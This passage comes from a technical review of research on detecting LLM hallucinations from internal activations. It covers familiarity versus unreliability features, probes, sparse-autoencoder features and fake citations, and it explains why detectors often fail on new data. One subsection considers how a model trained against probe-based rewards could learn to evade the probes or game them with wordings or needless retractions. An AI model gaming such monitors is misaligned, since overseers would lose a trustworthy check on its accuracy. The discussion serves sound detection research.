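Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025), in *Where Confabulation Lives*, looked for a single direction that corresponds to inventing facts. They wrote about 1,500 questions on eight topics, half about real entities and half about invented ones. They recorded the activations of Llama 3 8B at the end of each question, compressed them to two dimensions and trained a classifier to separate the two groups.

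A classifier trained on questions about celebrities was right 95.8% of the time on the other topics. One trained on medical questions was right only 51.2% of the time, although classifiers trained on most other topics worked well on medical questions. Ardoin and colleagues suggest that the compression, which doesn't use the labels, sometimes keeps the wrong dimensions.

Steering along the celebrity direction also changed the model's answers on the other topics. When asked about the early signs of "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", the model normally listed headaches and numbness, but with steering it replied that the disorder appeared to be fictional. Moderate steering had little effect on questions about real entities, but strong steering made the model deny knowing them too.

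The labels in this experiment record whether an entity exists. They don't record whether the model made something up, so the direction could simply represent unfamiliarity. Ardoin and colleagues argue against this with a second set of questions that mention the same names but require no knowledge of them:

| Question used for training | Accuracy on the other topics |
|---|---|
| Short biography of a celebrity | 94.2% |
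| Celebrity's date of birth | 93.9% |
| Last letter of the celebrity's name | 50.3% |
| Whether the name rhymes with "morning" | 47.8% |
| The name written in reverse | 71.2% |

They conclude that the direction captures how the model responds to a request for facts, not just whether the entity is known. That may be right, but the result has another explanation. The researchers read the activations at the end of the question, and a model doesn't need to carry information about a person's fame that far if it needs only the last letter of the name. A familiarity feature could still be active on the name itself. The compression might also have discarded this feature, since familiarity would explain little of the variation among spelling questions.

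### Familiar subjects and wrong facts

A familiarity feature can predict fabrications about unknown people almost perfectly but help little with errors about famous ones. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured both in the same Bielik models, which are Polish assistants with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The models answered questions about who or what something was, covering 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented examples each of athletes, cities, writers and musicians.

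Brzezinka expected recall to involve a few strongly active neurons and invention to involve many weakly active ones. One measure of this is

concentration = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

where pᵢ is neuron i's squared activation divided by the sum of all the squared activations in the layer. If one of four neurons does all the work, the concentration is 1. If all four are equally active, it is 4 × (1/4)², or 0.25. The other measure is the entropy of the same shares. Neither requires any training, and Brzezinka took both at the end of the question, before the model had written a word of its answer.

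The better of the two measures separated famous from invented entities with AUCs of 0.95 to 1.00, depending on the model and the type of entity. A linear probe reached 0.99 to 1.00. These scores count reversed rankings as successes and come from the best layer, so chance is well above 0.5. With shuffled labels, one run in twenty exceeded about 0.70 to 0.74. The results are still far above chance, and they remained above 0.9 for athletes when the layer was chosen using only half of the data.

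The measures separated famous people and places from obscure real ones (AUCs of 0.96 to 1.00) just as well as they separated famous ones from invented ones, so the spelling of invented names is unlikely to explain the result. They were much worse at telling obscure entities from invented ones, with AUCs of 0.65 to 0.82. The signal therefore tracks how well the model knows an entity and is a poor guide to whether the entity exists. Shared gaps in knowledge may also explain why probes transfer between models.

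Brzezinka then checked whether the signal predicts correct answers. A language model graded five answers about each famous athlete, accepting omissions but not invented achievements. The table shows how many of the 42 athletes each Bielik model described correctly all five times, and how well the activations separated these athletes from the rest.

| Model | Famous vs invented athletes, better measure (AUC) | Famous athletes always described correctly | Correct vs wrong, better measure (AUC) | Correct vs wrong, linear probe (AUC) |
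|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.95 | 6 of 42 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| 4.5B | 0.98 | 16 of 42 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 7B | 0.96 | 24 of 42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 11B | 0.97 | 33 of 42 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

The familiarity signal is about equally strong in all four models, while accuracy improves greatly with size. The AUCs for correct answers are mostly close to what shuffled labels can produce, and the 0.83 for the smallest model is based on only six athletes. The probe's 0.93 for the largest model is more promising, but Brzezinka treats it as suggestive because the sample is small and the results for the other models are inconsistent.

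In a typical error, a model credited the footballer Robert Lewandowski with a world championship he never won. A familiarity feature can't flag this fabrication because Lewandowski is one of the best-known people in the dataset. Measuring how much the model's five answers disagreed in meaning worked better, with AUCs of 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models. But that test included the obscure and invented athletes, so unfamiliarity would have helped there too.

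The Bielik models almost never acted on the signs of unfamiliarity in their activations. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of whom were obscure or invented, they declined twice and hedged once. Gemma 4 12B, asked the same questions, consistently declined for 24 of the 42 invented athletes and 28 of the 42 obscure ones, but for only 7 of the famous ones. A model can evidently register that a name is unfamiliar without acting on it, and whether it acts probably depends on how it was trained as an assistant.

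### Fiction and invented statements

In all these experiments, the entities that a model knows are real and well documented, so an unreliability feature and an unfamiliarity feature would behave in much the same way. To tell them apart, researchers need statements that are familiar to the model but come from sources that don't describe the real world, such as fiction.

In an earlier paper, *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used true and false statements about real things, along with statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which they labelled "neither". In 16 models, probes trained only to separate true from false often confidently classified the "neither" statements as one or the other. Probes with a third category did better, and also worked better on subjects they had not been trained on.

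Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models have a separate signal for statements they have no basis for judging. But the "neither" statements all contain made-up words, so part of the signal may be a response to strange spelling.

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) added fictional statements to these datasets, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", which comes from a cartoon. They also generated more invented statements, using names with roughly the same letter-pair frequencies as the fictional names, so that spelling is a less likely explanation for any difference between the two kinds of statement.

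A model's training data probably mentions Bikini Bottom many times, always in connection with a cartoon. A feature should therefore respond to Bikini Bottom if it represents text whose statements are often invented, but not if it represents unfamiliarity. A feature that represents unfamiliarity should respond strongly to Staakess, while the unreliability account makes no firm prediction because no source has ever mentioned the place. Comparing famous people with unknown ones cannot distinguish the two accounts in this way.

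Dies and colleagues used the contrast to study how easily a model gives up true beliefs. They put 100 fictional or invented statements in front of a true one and asked the model whether the true one was correct. The retraction rate is the share of the true statements accepted without this context that the model no longer accepted with it. The table gives the median rate across 21 models.

| Statements in the context | City locations | Word definitions |
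|---|---|---|
| Invented, spelled like real names | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Invented, spelled like fictional names | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Fictional | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Fictional, and true within the story | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Unfamiliar statements therefore disturbed the models' judgements more than familiar fiction did, though the difference was smaller for statements about medicines. Dies and colleagues also retrained a probe with either the fictional or the invented statements labelled as true, and measured the share of true statements it then rejected. This share was always below 0.08, and which type of statement had the larger effect varied by subject, so nearly all the evidence for the difference comes from the models' answers.

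If models treated everything unreal as coming from an unreliable source, fiction should have done about as much harm as invention. It did less, which suggests that familiarity matters separately. A reliability feature is still possible, because a hundred statements about places like Staakess might look like the work of an unreliable author, and fiction was far from harmless. Models may also represent fiction separately from misinformation, since novels are openly fictional, so it would be useful to add well-known hoaxes to the comparison.

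Dies and colleagues could not inspect the training data, so they had to assume that it contained the fictional material and not the invented names. They also measured whether models held on to true beliefs, not whether they hallucinated. A researcher could use the same statements for a more direct test by training a hallucination detector on a model's own errors and then checking whether it responds to statements about Bikini Bottom.

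### What each account predicts

Under the three accounts, a detector built from a hallucination feature would give warnings in different cases. The table uses Marie Curie, who was born in 1867, and Ottilie Varnbeck, the physicist invented earlier.

| Model's statement | If the feature represents unreliability | If it represents unfamiliarity | If it represents compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous myth: smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck | warning | no warning | warning if the user's question assumes that the myth is true |
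| Known fictional character: Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street | warning, if the model groups fiction with other unreliable text | no warning | no warning, because the model has an answer to give |
| Invented person: Ottilie Varnbeck was born on 3 March | warning only if confident detail about an untraceable person suggests an unreliable author | warning | warning, because the model should have declined |
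| Wrong date for a famous person: Marie Curie was born in 1871 | probably no warning, because the rest of the text looks reliable | no warning | warning if the model is guessing to satisfy the user |

Most of these studies use invented people and things, for which all three accounts can predict a warning, so a high score doesn't show which account is right. Tests with myths and fictional characters would separate unreliability from unfamiliarity, and tests with wrong dates for famous people would separate unfamiliarity from compliance. Lewandowski's non-existent championship is a test of the second kind, and the Bielik signal behaved there as a familiarity feature should.

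## Building and judging a detector

A developer can use an internal signal to warn users about hallucinations without knowing what the signal represents. The detector's usefulness depends on how many hallucinations it catches, how many false alarms it raises, and whether it improves on methods that need less computation. Good performance isn't in itself evidence for the second claim, because a familiarity feature could catch many of the same hallucinations.

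### A detector for invented names, dates and citations

Obeso and colleagues designed their detector to run while a model is writing, so that an application could highlight a made-up citation as it appears. The detector scores entities such as names, dates and citations rather than whole claims, because a claim may not be complete until the end of a sentence. Their probes also worked on text written by other models.

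The training data consisted of long answers that Claude Sonnet 4 had checked by searching the web, labelling each entity "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". A person who checked 50 of the entities agreed with 84% of the labels. Another check used paraphrased Wikipedia passages with 904 inserted errors. Claude caught 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. Labelling errors at these rates limit what a probe can learn and how accurately anyone can grade it.

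The researchers counted "insufficient information" as a hallucination, so a real person who doesn't appear on the web gets the same label as an invented one. Training therefore partly rewards the detector for flagging people who are real but obscure.

The probe reads the activations about 95% of the way through the network, which is layer 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. It gives every token a probability of belonging to a hallucinated entity, and the entity's score is the highest of these. Using the highest makes sense because the error may lie in a single token, such as the "02" in "born in 2002". The training loss gradually moves towards the same rule:

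loss = (1 − ω) × token errors + ω × errors of the highest-scoring token in each entity

Here ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, and each error is −ln of the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. Suppose the probe scores the four tokens of a wrong date at 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The average token error is 1.58, which is high because three of the tokens score low, but the error of the highest-scoring token is only 0.11.

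A second version of the detector also trains low-rank adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights. A weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B and A are long, thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16 contains about 131,000. Adapters improve detection but can change what the model writes. A penalty on changes in the output probabilities kept this effect small. With the penalty, the detector still reached an AUC of 0.89 on Llama 3.1 8B, and the adapted model's answers scored about as well as the original model's on a general quality test.

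The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The last column shows the share of hallucinations that the version with adapters caught when it raised false alarms on 10% of accurate items.

| Test | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | With adapters | Caught at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| Long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
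| Short trivia answers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| Mathematical solutions | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. For semantic entropy, the researcher samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing and measures the spread over the groups. If ten answers fall into groups of five, three and two, the semantic entropy is 1.49 bits. If all ten mean the same thing, it is zero. Computing semantic entropy takes several generations per question, whereas the probe needs no extra ones.

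The probes have the clearest advantage on long answers, where a model may be uncertain because there are many good ways to continue. On trivia the advantage is less consistent. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, token entropy had an AUC of 0.94, slightly higher than the linear probe's 0.92.

Good results on trivia also don't reliably predict good results on long answers. On long answers, linear probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 AUC below probes trained on long answers, no matter how many training examples they had. Probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 AUC of the trivia-trained probes on trivia.

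Obeso and colleagues also used the detector to make a model decline to answer questions. Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the difficult factual questions in SimpleQA and got fewer than 30% of those right. When the researchers stopped an answer whenever a token scored above a threshold, the remaining answers were more accurate, but a worthwhile reduction in hallucinations also removed about half of the correct answers. They therefore don't consider the detector ready for practical use.

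#### A hypothetical base-rate example

The AUC doesn't depend on how common hallucinations are, but the share of warnings that are correct does. Suppose a model's answers contain 1,000 entities, of which 50 are invented. A detector that catches 80% of the invented entities and wrongly flags 10% of the others will produce 40 correct warnings and 95 false alarms. Only about 30% of its 135 warnings will be correct.

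If 300 of the 1,000 entities were invented, the same detector would catch 240 of them and raise 70 false alarms, so 77% of its warnings would be right. For 80% of its warnings to be right when only 50 entities are invented, it could raise at most 10 false alarms, about 1% of the accurate entities. The same detector's warnings therefore become less reliable as the model improves and invents fewer entities.

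### Probes as a training reward

Developers can also use probes during training to make a model hallucinate less. *Features as Rewards* (2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes this for Gemma 3 12B. One probe finds entities in the model's answers, and a second classifies them as hallucinated or not. When the second probe flags an entity, the model inserts a correction or retraction into its answer, and two further probes grade the insertion. Reinforcement learning then makes highly graded insertions more likely.

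The main advantage is cost. About 360 training steps cost $2,500, which would have paid for only three to five steps with Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search as the judge.

On 999 prompts held out from training, hallucinations fell by 58% when the model could choose among 32 candidate insertions each time. Goodfire divides the reduction into three parts:

- 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer errors in the first place.
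- 35 points came from fewer later errors once an insertion had dealt with an earlier one.
- 12.5 points came from the corrections and retractions themselves.

So most of the improvement depends on running the detector while the model writes. Even before the training, inserting corrections reduced later errors by 24.9 points.

Goodfire suggests that an early error may lead to others that build on it, or that a visible correction may make the model more careful about facts in general. We would expect the second if the model has a reliability feature, since text that corrects its own mistakes looks like the work of a careful author, but these results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

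Goodfire also considers why a model might not already use information that a probe can read. One reason it suggests is that the model may not be confident the task calls for facts, because people also ask models to write fiction. This is close to the hypothesis that models track what sort of text they are producing, but Goodfire presents it only as a possibility.

#### Whether training teaches evasion

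Rewarding a model for low hallucination scores could make it hallucinate less. It could also change the model's activations so that the probe no longer detects hallucinations, even though they continue.

Goodfire guarded against this by running the probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which reads the text written by the model being trained. The trained model's own activations don't directly affect the reward, so training doesn't reward changing them to evade the probes. After training, the probes worked equally well on the trained model's activations.

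This blocks the most direct form of evasion, but the model could still learn wordings that the probes wrongly accept, or retract true statements because retractions score well. Only an independent fact-check of its text could reveal either problem. Goodfire calls the survival of the probes a first data point, and much longer training might produce a different result.

### Sparse features, a mean shift and fake citations

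#### Sparse features

The detectors above use all of a layer's activations. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, instead used a small number of sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 9B. They first looked for the layers where the features of hallucinated examples move away from the average for factual ones, and settled on layers 23 to 35. They then scored each feature by how far it favours the wrong answer over the right one:

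score = a × (d · u_wrong − d · u_correct)

Here a is the feature's activation, d is its direction, and each u is the vector the model uses to compute an output token's logit. If a is 2, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the wrong answer's logit and subtracts 0.3 from the right answer's, the feature's score is 2 × (0.5 + 0.3), or 1.6. The detector was a linear probe on the 100 highest-scoring features.

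Its AUC was 0.93 on HaluEval, the dataset it was trained on, and 0.80 on TriviaQA, which it had not seen. HaloScope, a detector that uses the ordinary activations, reached 0.84 and 0.79. The lead over HaloScope shrank from 0.09 on HaluEval to 0.01 on TriviaQA.

The features are easier to interpret than a direction in raw activation space. One was active when the model wrongly gave the year as 1993, and another when it confused Tesla with Edison or Newton with Einstein. Both seem to be signs of particular mistakes rather than general representations of unreliable text.

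*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found no consistent benefit from sparse features. It tested Llama 2 7B on RAGTruth, a dataset in which models answer questions from a given text, describe a business from structured data, or summarise news.

| Task | AUC with sparse features | AUC of a linear probe on activations |
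|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Describing a business | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Summarising news | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| All tasks together | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The two studies used different models, autoencoders and ways of choosing features, so this doesn't refute HalluSAE. But HalluSAE's main comparison doesn't include a carefully tuned linear probe, and such probes can be hard to beat.

#### A mean shift

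Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, argue that elaborate detectors are unnecessary. They gave three models factual and hallucinated answers from existing datasets and computed the difference between the two average activations:

δ = average for hallucinated answers − average for factual answers

Projecting activations onto this single direction gave an average AUC of 0.83. A regularised linear probe (one with a penalty on large weights) reached 0.95, and a small neural network did no better.

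A linear probe can beat δ because it can give noisier activations less weight. Suppose the means of the two groups differ by 1 on each of two independent, normally distributed activations, whose variances are 1 and 9. δ weights them equally and gives an AUC of 0.67. The best linear probe gives the noisier activation one-ninth as much weight as the other and reaches 0.77.

Lee and colleagues also found that detection fell to chance, 0.50, when they removed δ from the activations. They take this as evidence that the signal is mainly a mean shift, but the result was almost guaranteed. Removing δ makes the two averages equal, and logistic regression can't separate groups with equal averages, whatever else distinguishes them. The figure of 0.83 is better evidence of how much of the signal one direction contains.

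The direction is also specific to its data. Directions from different datasets were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.12. In a small test on 817 answers written by Qwen 2.5 7B itself, the direction learned from the prepared TruthfulQA answers had an AUC of only 0.48, compared with 0.94 for a probe on the prepared answers. Lee and colleagues state that their conclusions don't extend to text a model generates. The result on Qwen's own answers is more important for the second claim, because fabrications are also the model's own output.

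#### Fake citations

Citations are a useful test because each part can be wrong independently of the others. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine models produce about 108,000 references on 50 computer-science topics without search access. The researchers checked each reference's authors, title, venue, year and DOI (a permanent identifier) against a bibliographic database, then rechecked doubtful cases with web search. Two experts agreed with 93% of the resulting labels in a sample of 200.

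Authors were usually the hardest part of a reference to get right. When asked for 15 references at a time, Qwen 2.5 32B got the authors right in 13% of them, the title in 40%, and every part in 8%.

The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each part of a citation, using only that part's tokens. The probes had AUCs of 0.81 to 0.92 when tested on the same part with topics held out from training, but 0.46 to 0.59 when tested on a different part. Errors in authors therefore don't appear to share a readily usable direction with errors in titles, venues or years.

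Obeso and colleagues nevertheless trained one detector that works on names, dates and citations together. A probe trained on several kinds of error can do this by combining several directions, as the work on general and subject-specific truth directions showed. The parts of a citation also consist of very different tokens, such as digits for the year and names for the authors, and this difference alone could disrupt a probe trained on only one part. Training a probe on four parts and testing it on the fifth would be a fairer way to look for a common signal.

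The probes may also respond partly to the words themselves. The probe for years did best at layer 2 of 64, where the activations still mostly reflect the token being read. If certain years are more common in wrong references, a classifier given only the year might do nearly as well.

Chen, Quan and colleagues then looked for neurons that predict errors, much as in the work on H-Neurons. Quadrupling the activations of the 224 neurons that predicted title errors cut correct titles from 76% to 5%, while switching those neurons off raised the figure to 83%. The drop is clear, but the improvement is less certain because each condition had only about 100 references.

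### Detectors that fail on new data

A detector can do well on a mixed dataset by recognising the type of task. Dubanowska and colleagues demonstrated this on RAGTruth with a rule that flags all descriptions of businesses and only those. In the test data for Llama 2 7B, 82% of these descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with about 35% of the answers to questions and 34% of the summaries. With equal numbers of each, the rule catches 54% of hallucinated responses (82 of every 151) and leaves 88% of accurate ones unflagged (131 of every 149). The AUC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of these two shares, here 0.71.

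This rule does not check for hallucinations, yet it matched Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, which scored 0.70. ReDeEP, a more elaborate detector that compares how much a model draws on the given text and on its own memory, reached 0.73. When each task was scored separately, ReDeEP reached only 0.64 for questions, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40 for business descriptions. Dubanowska and colleagues showed that a linear probe on the last token identified the business task perfectly, so a probe could easily exploit the shortcut.

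They also trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, where a model answers questions about Wikipedia passages. Overall AUCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.55. Moving between tasks within RAGTruth caused similar losses.

Some of these figures may overstate the failure. In several tests across tasks, the sparse-feature classifier flagged every response and had an AUC of exactly 0.5. This suggests that the researchers computed its AUC from yes-or-no decisions rather than the underlying scores. A detector whose scores all shift upwards on a new dataset would then look useless, even if it still ranked hallucinations above accurate answers. A developer could fix such a detector by moving its threshold.

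But other work confirms that transfer is unreliable. In *DECK* (2026), a probe on Llama 3 8B had AUCs of 0.70 to 0.74 on held-out trivia questions. On SelfAware, a dataset that includes unanswerable questions, the same kind of probe failed at layers 16 and 32 and was only slightly better than chance at layers 8 and 24. Obeso and colleagues' success on medical answers shows that some transfer is possible, though their training data was broad and, like the medical answers, long-form. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend looking for narrower kinds of hallucination, and say their results don't prove that general detection is impossible.

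### Whether hidden states add to the output

Even an accurate probe is of limited use if the model's output gives the same information. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked models whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others contained one altered detail. Qwen3 0.6B answered "yes" every time, so it was right half the time, yet a linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96.

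This looks like hidden knowledge, but most of it was also in the output. Before choosing a word, the model computes a score for each option, and the researchers used the difference:

margin = score for "yes" − score for "no"

The margin was always positive, so the model always answered "yes", but the margin was larger for valid conclusions. It separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.89. Requiring a larger margin before accepting a "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the margin had an AUC of 0.98, and the probe improved on that by less than 0.01.

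The gap can be larger. On a task of following short paths through a grid, the probe scored 0.70 and the margin 0.59. Both tasks test reasoning over given information, so the results may not apply to recalling facts.

Villuri and colleagues report that a classifier using ten features of the visible answer matched or beat the probes on text that models generate freely. They also warn that errors in automatic grading can inflate a probe's score. If a rule wrongly marks long answers as incorrect, for example, a probe can score well just by detecting length, and it will continue to do so on any dataset graded by the same rule.

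Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much hidden states (activations) add to a strong baseline that combines the information available from the output. Including them raised the AUC by about 0.004 for open-ended answers and 0.039 for multiple-choice questions.

Much of a probe's apparent success may also come from recognising difficult or unfamiliar questions. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe was 2.4 percentage points better than the best baseline built from the prompt at predicting whether answers would be right, but 2.5 points worse on questions about obscure subjects. Although these differences are within the noise, they fit this explanation.

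#### Multiple-choice questions

Internal signals may show a large advantage on multiple-choice questions because the baseline is weak. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) used 50 questions to find a direction in the model's activations, defined as the average difference between those for right and wrong answers. Choosing the option furthest along this direction scored up to 32 percentage points higher on factual tests than choosing the option with the most probable wording.

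Comparing the probabilities a model gives to the wording of each answer option is a weak way to find out what it would answer, because those probabilities depend on style as well as truth. Showing the model all the options and asking it to pick one by letter would be fairer, and the direction's advantage might then be much smaller.

The direction did not help with text the model had generated itself. Using it to choose among five answers to each trivia question gave an accuracy of 35.3%, slightly below the 36.0% of the model's usual answer. Choosing a correct answer whenever one of the five was correct would have given 46.7%.

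#### Where internal signals still help

Some results favour the probes. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. When comparing answers to different questions, hidden states from early in the reasoning added little to a baseline that included difficulty, but they still helped to separate two answers to the same question. Familiarity can't explain this second result, just as it can't explain the result of Orgad and colleagues' test with 30 sampled answers.

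In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes could detect when a model's chain of reasoning contained corrupted information, but the model's stated confidence mostly reflected whether the final answer looked plausible. Asking a model how sure it is can therefore be much less informative than examining its output probabilities.

A probe may be most useful to developers for long answers, where it can mark a doubtful name without the model having to generate the answer several times. If a probe detects hallucinations only slightly better than the model's output does, that is not evidence against a reliability feature. If the model represented its answer as unreliable and lowered its output probabilities accordingly, a probe would add nothing even though the feature existed.

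### Controls for a reliability feature

Four controls would help show whether a detector reads a reliability feature. Each addresses a different explanation for a high score.

| Control | How to apply it | What to expect from a reliability feature |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | Train a classifier on the same text without access to the model's activations | The detector should do clearly better |
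| Matched style and topic | Compare accurate and invented answers with the same subject, length, format and degree of obscurity | The score should still separate them |
| Unseen domains | Train on some subjects and kinds of task and test on others, reporting each result separately | The score should remain well above chance |
| Familiar but false claims | Use well-known myths, such as that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon | The detector should give a warning, although the claim is familiar |

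The text-only classifier should be capable enough to pick up tone and vocabulary. Lee and colleagues found that answer length alone gave AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.61, which rules out length but not these other cues. A test using myths would also need equally familiar true statements, because otherwise a detector could pass by flagging everything.

A truth direction could pass all four controls, so researchers would also need the comparison proposed earlier, which varies the source while keeping the statements true. Unlike a truth direction, a reliability feature should respond to the accurate parts of an unreliable document.

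This difference could also affect what a detector learns. Obeso and colleagues trained their detector to give accurate names low scores, even right after invented ones. But if a model represents its own text as the work of an unreliable author, that representation should persist through the accurate names, so this training makes the detector less likely to rely on it. A detector trained to score whole passages would be better suited to finding the representation, but less useful for showing a reader which name to check.
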